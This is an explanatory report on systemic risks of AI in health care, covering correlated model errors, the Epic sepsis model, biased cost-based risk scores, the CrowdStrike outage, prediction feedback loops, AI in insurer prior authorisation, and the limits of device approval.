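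They tested whether sharing training data raises this number. Using public datasets, they trained several models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the models once on the same examples and once on separate examples drawn from the same source. Sharing examples generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, though not in every test. The models' error rates were almost identical in both arrangements, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have seen little difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness check by group could miss it.

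The results for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. In tests on photographs of faces, models built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on a single dataset. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. The adaptation method that left the foundation model unchanged produced more shared failures than full retraining did. A shared foundation model is therefore a reason to test two hospital products together, but it does not show that they will fail the same patients.

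How well this idea fits health care depends on how many models assess each patient. The measure assumes that everyone deals with every decision-maker, but a patient who arrives by ambulance with a severe infection is assessed by only one hospital's model. The idea fits better when patients get second opinions, are screened repeatedly, or have their request, X-ray and ward observations each processed by AI in turn. Each later step is supposed to give the service another chance to notice what an earlier one missed, but that chance is lost if the models at every step share the same blind spot.

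### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

Commercial products from different companies can have many errors in common, so buying from several suppliers may not remedy this. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems from three suppliers on each of eleven datasets, covering recognition of speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems were wrong 22%, 26% and 47% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the recordings, but the actual figure was 12.9%. The same pattern appeared on every dataset.

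Improvements did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one company improved its system, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

Toups and colleagues also compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease. Members of each group tended to be right or wrong on the same images, dermatologists more so than models, so a second human opinion is not fully independent either. But the models agreed more on images of darker skin, in both errors and correct answers, while the dermatologists' agreement did not vary with skin tone. A patient with darker skin might therefore gain less from a second AI opinion.

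Large language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for newer models, the products good enough for hospitals may be less diverse than the market as a whole.

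The finding also matters when hospitals use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A hospital that used a second language model to check AI-drafted notes could expect to miss some errors for this reason. The number is unknown because the study used examination questions and job applications rather than clinical notes.

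Such comparisons depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement rests on the baseline, models and questions the researcher chooses. Two good radiologists would both miss a tumour that barely shows on the image, even if they had learned from different teachers. Toups and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that what is hard for a model may be easy for a person and that they had no difficulty labelling the examples they inspected. If every product misses a patient's cancer, a second product does not help her, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal to the buyer, because a different supplier can correct an error that comes from shared data but not one that comes from a poor image.

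### The Epic Sepsis Model

The clearest hospital example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company, sells electronic health record software and offers its customers prediction models that run inside it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025, and that it trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals before offering them to the rest.

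Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the chosen alert threshold, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays (about 6,900), and only 12% of those (about 840) involved sepsis. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the test and uses the case to argue that such models need the kind of planning that public health authorities do for emergencies.

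The Michigan researchers also found lower overall performance than Epic had reported. They measured an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

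Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold can change how many alerts staff receive, but it could not have raised the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's reply therefore answers the criticism of the AUROC only if retraining on local data would have improved the model's scores.

Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues combined three studies with 922,754 patient records and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of the three covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published tests. The common-cause calculation above is too simple because the model did not perform equally badly at every hospital. The hospitals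 had all relied on the same optimistic validation, but how far the model fell short of it depended on each hospital's patients and ways of working.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in four US health systems, running the old model silently alongside for comparison (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

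| Across the four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged stays with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and its results were in line with what Epic had told the researchers. But even at the best site, about three in four flagged stays did not involve sepsis, and the study did not examine whether the model saves lives. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37 with the same software. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting, which is one reason to check the model locally before using it.

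Repairs can also spread slowly. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 were still using the original.

A hospital may take other predictions besides sepsis from its record supplier. Patel and colleagues pooled the evidence on five Epic models. Three performed below the range Epic had reported, while the one that predicts deterioration on the ward did about as well as reported. A hospital that takes all its predictions from one company therefore depends on that company's testing methods as well as on each model. Shared foundation models create a further dependence that is harder to see. A hospital that buys note-taking software from one company and triage software from another may be relying on the same language model for both.

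### A shared assumption and a shared calculator

A model can also do harm by accurately predicting the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care.

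The study compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

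The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on an experiment in which the model predicted a mixture of health and cost, and this cut the measured bias by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed out that other developers, including universities and government agencies, used cost in the same way. A hospital that switched supplier could easily have bought another model based on the same assumption.

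In the English case, the fault was in the software around the formula, not in the formula itself. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. General practices ran it inside their record systems, most of which came from two companies, EMIS and TPP. In 2016 it emerged that TPP's system, SystmOne, had incorrectly matched some codes in patients' records to QRISK2, so some people received the wrong score.

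A wrong score could lead to too little treatment or too much. National guidance recommended offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to people with a ten-year risk of 10% or more. If the calculator failed to count a risk factor, it might put a man's risk at 8% instead of 11%, and his doctor would have no reason to offer him a statin. An error in the other direction could lead a doctor to prescribe a statin the patient did not need.

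The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, said in May 2016 that clinical advice put the risk to patients as low and that only a limited number might have received a wrong score. Grimes and Oskrochi give a figure of 270,000 people, which seems more than limited, but it does not show how many of them had the wrong treatment or came to harm. Practices on other record systems could use the same published formula without this fault. A national review of QRISK2 itself would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the component that the affected practices shared, the link between their records and the formula.

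### A precedent outside AI: the CrowdStrike outage

Software with no medical purpose can also disrupt many hospitals at once. CrowdStrike's Falcon program protects computers against attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers around the world at the same time, and those that installed it crashed. Some hospitals lost access to patient records and cancelled operations.

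*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing services every few hours to detect criminal attacks, so they could compare 19 July with the two weeks on either side. They detected disruption at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly connected with patient care, such as access to scans, monitoring of unborn babies, and the transfer of documents between hospitals. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff rotas. Most of the rest were unrelated to care or could not be identified.

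Of the services whose recovery time could be determined from the scans, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. Staff had to repair each computer by hand, because a crashed computer could not receive a fix over the internet.

These figures measure lost services rather than injured patients. Most of the sampled hospitals used Epic records, and the scans could not show whether staff had a workaround. Still, the outage resembles the shared-model column of the invented calculation more closely than any of the AI cases does, since a third of the hospitals had trouble on the same morning. It also shows that using different AI models gives only partial protection. In the invented chest X-ray network, the five hospitals could each choose a different tool and still lose all five tools if the company whose platform carries the images had an outage.

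### When sharing is safer, and when diversity is

The case for sharing a model is strong, and one reason is that faults become easier to detect. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000. A hospital using the product on 2,000 patients a year would see one case every five years and would probably take it for bad luck. A hundred such hospitals would see 20 cases a year, and somebody could recognise the pattern if the reports reached one place. Wong and colleagues could compare 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems because all four ran the same model.

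Testing also becomes more thorough. If a health service can check 10,000 cases, it can use them all to test one model or use 100 to test each of 100 models. If a model gets 5 of 100 cases wrong, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. If it gets 500 of 10,000 wrong, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%. Small hospitals gain the most, since few of them employ anyone who could run or interpret such a test.

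The supplier of a shared product can also correct it centrally for all users, as was possible with the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and the calculator in SystmOne. The Epic and CrowdStrike cases show the limits of this advantage. A hospital that keeps the old version does not benefit from the repair, and a faulty update can reach every user through the same channel as a repair.

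Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of failing together depends on whether hospitals can cover for one another. Suppose that better testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious fault in the shared model from 5% to 1%. The average number of hospitals with a fault then falls from five to one. This is a clear gain if the fault is a tendency to miss sepsis, because other hospitals cannot notice the illness in patients they never see. But if the fault is an outage, the shared model does worse. It leaves an average of 0.9 hospitals a year without cover, compared with 0.02 for the separate models, even though each separate model is five times as likely to fail.

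Diversity therefore helps when a patient or hospital can turn to an alternative, the alternative makes different mistakes, and somebody has tested it properly. A second reading of a mammogram by a radiologist who has not seen the AI's marks can meet all three conditions. If a hundred hospitals each use a different note-taking product, none of the conditions is reliably met. Each patient's notes go through one product, and the products may run on the same language model. Nobody has the staff to test them all, so the variety mainly adds untested products.

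For many uses, two or three well-tested products would be a reasonable compromise, provided that each hospital can keep working if its own product fails. Suppliers could send each update to a few hospitals first and wait before releasing it to the others. This would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, but it would not have helped with the cost-based risk score, which worked as its developers intended.

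## What happens when AI systems and institutions react to one another?

When a model predicts that a patient will become seriously ill, someone often treats her, and the treatment changes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes medical predictions hard to check. The outcome also goes into the patient's record, and developers later use such records to build or retrain models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on these "performative predictions", which alter the data that later models depend on.

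Organisations also react to one another's AI. If an insurer uses software to refuse more requests, doctors have a reason to use software that writes more persuasive requests.

### How acting on a prediction changes the data

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 30% risk of a serious infection without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, staff treat all 1,000, and 150 get the infection instead of 300. The hospital's records now contain 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of age, illnesses and blood results, of whom 15% had the infection. A developer who retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment will get a model that estimates such patients' risk at 15%.

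If the hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 20%, the new model no longer flags these patients, so they go untreated and 300 of the next 1,000 fall ill. Retraining on that year's records alone would restore the estimate of 30%, and the hospital would start treating them again. The hospital could alternate between good and bad years even though neither the infection nor the treatment had changed. If developers mixed old and new records, the estimate would fall somewhere in between, and the patients would be treated only if it was above 20%.

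The original model also appears to get worse. It predicted 300 infections and only 150 occurred, so a manager might withdraw it for overestimating the risk, even though the treatment prevented the other 150. Balcarcel and colleagues call this a negative feedback loop, in which the model becomes a "victim of its own success".

The people who act on a prediction and the people who retrain the model may work for different organisations. Every month, Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA for almost everyone in the country, which estimates their risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. General practitioners (GPs) can use it to decide who needs extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the records of about 4.8 million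 residents between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already see version 3. If GPs had prevented admissions by following up patients with a particular risk factor more closely, that factor would look less dangerous in the records, and version 4 would underestimate its effect. Patients with the same risk factor could then get scores that are too low, even at practices that gave them no extra follow-up.

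Liley and colleagues anticipated this hazard but did not measure its size. They suggested showing GPs whichever score is higher, which would slightly reduce accuracy. They also found that a model trained once and never updated showed no significant loss of accuracy when applied up to three years later, so frequent retraining is not always necessary.

### The 2023 simulation

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage this feedback could do. Using records of 130,000 critical care admissions to New York's Mount Sinai hospitals and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they built models to predict whether patients would die or suddenly lose kidney function (acute kidney injury) in their first five days of intensive care. They then simulated what would happen to the models if doctors acted on the predictions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health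 Care Setting?* explains the three scenarios, and I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses.

| Scenario | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
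| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom a model does not flag. If specificity falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the share of these patients who trigger false alarms doubles from 20% to 40%.

The scenario with the kidney model matters most for a health service with many suppliers. Warnings that prevent kidney injury also prevent some deaths, so patients with early signs of kidney trouble survive more often than they used to. A model trained on the new records to predict death will underestimate the risk to patients who have those signs and go untreated. Its developer may work for another company and not know that the kidney model exists.

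A simulation like this can show that feedback can degrade models built on realistic patient records, but not how often this happens, because the researchers must assume how often doctors follow a warning and how well the treatment works. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, said the findings were no reason to consider predictive models unreliable, but that the models needed regular maintenance. Vaid recommended that hospitals keep track of the patients whose care a prediction has influenced.

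Evidence from live care is harder to interpret. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Their behaviour changed although nobody had altered the models, their thresholds or their intended use. Feedback could have contributed, but so could changes in patients, staffing or how staff recorded data.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

In the infection example, treatment prevented the predicted outcome. A prediction can also cause the predicted outcome, as when staff withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do poorly.

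van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the people it helps most.

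An accuracy check would miss this harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Under the old policy, which gives the fast-growing group radiotherapy, the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, is 0.60. Under the new policy, which withholds it from them, 20 more patients die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups doubles.

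van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only patients whose predicted probability of an outcome exceeds a threshold. If the policy reserves treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment makes neither group's outlook worse, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. The policy harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that works for that group. Neither condition mentions how accurate the model was beforehand, so excellent test results offer no protection.

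The same change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on the old policy and the new one:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
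| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The infection example belongs in the last row. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a hospital adopts a model, and the proof does not cover that situation.

A risk model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because its predictions still match the outcomes only if nobody's treatment changed or the changes didn't affect the outcomes.

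Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the lungs. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so he does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for patients like him. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no data to show it.

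The prediction may have been right, and he might have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. In both cases, the record shows a patient with a poor prognosis who died without treatment, so neither doctors nor anyone who trains a model on such records can learn from these deaths whether the predictions are sound.

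### Correcting for treatment

The obvious remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for the share of flagged patients who would have had the bad outcome:

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model ÷ proportion flagged)

Here the model's effect is the change it causes in the outcome rate among all patients. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients in the infection example come from a hospital with 10,000 patients. The model then flags 10% of patients, and the 150 infections it prevents lower the overall rate by 1.5 percentage points. The observed share of flagged patients who develop an infection is 15%, so the corrected share is 0.15 + 0.015 ÷ 0.10, or 30%, which is their true risk without treatment.

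Nobody can observe the 150 infections that did not happen, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from the effect of the treatment. This requires records of everything that influenced both who got treated and who fell ill, and no test can confirm that the records include all of it. If treatment is simply added to the model as another input, the model may associate it with a higher risk, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. Ansari and colleagues' correction worked well in simulations, where they knew the right answer, but they have not tested it in a hospital.

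Randomisation avoids much of this guesswork. A hospital could hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and check the model on them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff regard the model as part of good care. If researchers have already run a randomised trial of the treatment, they can test a model on the control group, whose outcomes the treatment did not affect, but this ignores the data from everyone who was treated. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) proposes reweighting the treated patients so that they resemble people who would, or would not, have had the outcome without treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

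These methods measure a model's accuracy, which the radiotherapy example shows is the wrong measure of whether patients benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not, and compare patients' outcomes. Such a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. Balcarcel and colleagues also discuss models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For the patient with lung failure, such a model would compare his chance of survival with and without ECMO. These models need better data than ordinary ones, ideally from randomised trials.

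*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier, partial remedy of giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This is possible only if the hospital has recorded which outcomes were influenced, as Vaid recommended.

### Insurers and providers

US insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They increasingly use AI to check requests against their coverage rules, while hospitals and doctors use language models to draft requests and appeals against refusals. In a survey that state insurance regulators published in 2025, 84% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning for some purpose. This figure includes uses such as fraud detection, so it does not show how often AI contributes to refusals.

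The best figures on refusals come from Medicare Advantage, private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own insurance. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these plans decided almost 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million (6.4%). Patients or doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

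The high success rate suggests that many refusals were wrong, but the four-in-five rate may not apply to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Successful appeals account for just under 10% of all refusals, and nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million refusals that were not appealed would have been overturned. The figures also combine decisions that involved AI with those that did not, so they cannot show that AI causes refusals.

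That link is the subject of lawsuits. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They alleged that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short payment for nursing home care, overriding the patients' doctors, and that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. The 90% figure is based on how often appeals succeeded, so it has the weakness just described. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead and dismissed others. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

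Providers' use of AI can change what these statistics mean. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, doctors appeal against 120, and 96 appeals (80%) succeed. Software then makes appeal letters almost effortless to write, and doctors appeal against 500 of the next 1,000 refusals. If only 40% of the 380 extra appeals succeed, the total is 248 successes and the success rate falls to about 50%. The insurer could cite this fall as proof that its refusals have become more accurate, although their accuracy hasn't changed and 152 more patients have got their treatment.

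The insurer might respond by using AI to screen the appeals or by asking for more documents, which providers could then use AI to supply. Each side would be acting sensibly, but both would spend more on the dispute while the patient waited. Patients of a small practice that still wrote its letters without AI could end up worse off than before either side had it. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the Medicare Advantage figures whether it is happening.

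Insurers' refusals also limit the data available for training AI models. If a patient goes without a treatment because her insurer refused to pay for it, no record will show whether it would have helped her. A model trained on past decisions can reproduce them, but it cannot identify which refusals were mistakes unless somebody appealed or the patient got the treatment anyway.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

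The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is now testing this kind of review in traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs itself. It announced the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Private companies use AI and other technology to review requests for selected services. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot began on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031.

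The payment scheme has attracted particular concern. The companies receive a percentage of the savings associated with reduced spending (DLA Piper, 2026). CMS believes this will not encourage them to refuse requests, because it will monitor refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot. How well this works depends on how reliably CMS can detect wrong refusals, and appeals will reveal only some of them. The American College of Physicians also warned of unintended consequences in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

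The case for such review is that some care is wasteful or fraudulent, and that unnecessary procedures expose patients to risk as well as cost. CMS says the purpose of WISeR is to reduce fraud, waste and abuse. Insurers add that automation speeds up approvals, which are the great majority of decisions. In June 2025 their trade association, AHIP, announced a commitment to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, if the request includes the necessary documents. Faster approval would benefit patients, and insurers could achieve it without letting software refuse any requests.

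Congress may end the pilot. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that six House members introduced a bill in November 2025 to stop WISeR. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR counts as a rule that Congress can disapprove. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026), an article on a medical billing website, reported on 8 July that WISeR was still in force and a Senate resolution to repeal it was awaiting a vote. CMS says that a licensed clinician, not the software, recommends any refusal to pay.

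### AI agents that act without a person at each step

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as ordering a test, booking a bed and sending a referral. In the examples so far, a person usually acts on the AI's output and so has a chance to notice a mistake. When one agent passes work directly to another, the second may act on a wrong output as if it were correct.

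Suppose five AI agents handle successive steps of a patient's discharge from hospital, and each does its step correctly 98% of the time. About 10% of discharges will contain an error if nobody checks the agents' work, or about 2% if a person reviews every step and catches four errors in five. These figures assume that errors are independent and that reviewers keep checking carefully. But agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, and reviewers who approve almost everything may stop checking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that close agreement between a model and its users may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance.

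Agents can also cause trouble when each one works as intended. Imagine that five hospitals have 40 patients between them who each need a place in a rehabilitation unit, and the region's units have 50 places. Each hospital's agent aims to discharge patients quickly, so it reserves two places per patient in case one falls through. The first 25 patients take up all 50 places, and the other 15 stay in hospital although there is room for everyone. Other agents may respond to the apparent shortage by reserving places even earlier.

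Human discharge coordinators could cause the same shortage, but more slowly, and one of them would probably call a unit and discover that half its reservations were duplicates. Agents could cause it within minutes. A test of any one hospital's agent would show only that it found places quickly. A rule in the shared booking system allowing one reservation per patient would fix the problem, but somebody would need the authority to impose it on all five hospitals.

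Agents that belong to organisations with opposing interests may have no such shared rule. A hospital's agent could submit a request, an insurer's agent could refuse it, and the two could exchange appeals and demands for documents before any doctor knew there was a dispute. Each organisation would have a log of its own agent's actions, but investigators would need both logs to work out why the patient waited.

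These examples show how interacting agents could cause harm, but they are based on reasoning rather than findings from live care. In *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), who work for the company Instil-IT, describe a prototype platform that coordinates several agents within a hospital and applies a common set of legal and safety rules to them. They report substantial reductions in turnaround times and paperwork in simulations using synthetic hospital data. The test involved no patients, so it cannot show whether the agents would be safe in a hospital. The platform's central layer of rules also depends on one organisation controlling all the agents, which a hospital could arrange for its own departments but not for its insurers, suppliers and neighbouring institutions.

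## Why does an approved AI product not guarantee safe care?

Approval lets a company sell an AI product for a stated purpose. Reviewers examine the product, its intended use and the company's evidence to date. They do not examine the hospitals that will use the product, many of which have not yet decided to buy it.

The evidence for an approved AI product may be limited. In the UK, manufacturers can put the lowest-risk devices, known as Class I, on the market on their own declaration. A commission that advised the MHRA, the UK's device regulator, in 2026 found that many AI products take this route, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023)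 cites a finding that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a large proportion of AI systems on retrospective evidence alone, meaning that developers had run the software on past cases.

IDx-DR is an AI product that checks people with diabetes for eye disease. It is approved for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. In the main trial, researchers compared its results with the majority verdict of three expert readers. They required a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) above 75% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 77.5%. The trial did not test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or whether their disease progressed more slowly. A clinic could therefore use IDx-DR exactly as approved and do its patients little good, for instance if the nearest specialist had no appointments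 for a year.

Accurate products often bring no measurable benefit. McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials were not shown to be better than standard care. Sujan, White and colleagues add in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) that the few evaluations in real care generally find a smaller improvement than retrospective studies suggest.

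### A promise with conditions

The manufacturer shows that the product performs at a given level if certain conditions hold. Patients need that performance, so somebody has to make sure the conditions hold. In the invented network, the chest X-ray tool's accuracy depends on roughly the first six conditions below, and any benefit to the patient depends on all ten.

| Condition | Who mainly determines it |
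|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the manufacturer's tests | The local population and the doctors who refer them |
| The X-ray machines produce similar images | Radiology department |
| Radiographers position patients correctly | Radiographers |
| Every image reaches the tool | Platform company |
| The alert threshold is the one tested | Hospital and manufacturer |
| Each result goes to the right patient's record | Hospital and its records supplier |
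| A radiologist sees the flag in time | Hospital |
| The radiologist gives the flag suitable weight | Radiologist |
| A CT slot is free | Managers of the shared scanners |
| The cancer clinic can see the patient promptly | Cancer clinic |

Suppose each of the ten conditions holds for 98% of patients, independently of the others. All ten then hold for 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of patients. The manufacturer's evidence does not apply to the other 18%. The tool may still help those patients, but it may also miss their cancer. A manager who audits the conditions one at a time will see 98% for each, and may not notice that the evidence does not apply to nearly one patient in five.

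The conditions are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes. A badly planned change of records system could interrupt the supply of images, send results to the wrong records and hide flags from radiologists, all at once. Without independence, the share of patients for whom every condition holds could be anywhere from 80% (if no patient is affected by more than one failure) to 98% (if every failure affects the same patients). The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. Failures that cluster affect fewer patients, but affect those patients more severely. If failures are independent, a patient affected by any failure is affected by 1.1 on average. If they coincide completely, she is affected by all ten, including the failure of checks that might have caught the others.

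Such a list omits some conditions because nobody thinks of them as part of the device's job. Mark Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imagined AI pump that adjusts insulin by itself in intensive care. In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, Sujan points out that a nurse who checks a pump also finds out how the patient is feeling. A trial could show that the AI pump controls blood sugar better than a nurse does but miss the effect of nurses visiting the bedside less often.

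### Two safety cases for one product

England has one clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy them, DCB0160. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional trained in digital safety. They also require a hazard log and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

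The manufacturer writes one safety case for the product and can give it to every customer. Each deployer writes its own, covering its staff, its ways of working and the other systems it connects to the product. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer controls what hazards it can through design, then tells the deployer which precautions the deployer has to take, known as "transferred" controls. Deployers have a right to see the manufacturer's safety case report and a duty to assess the transferred controls and put them in place.

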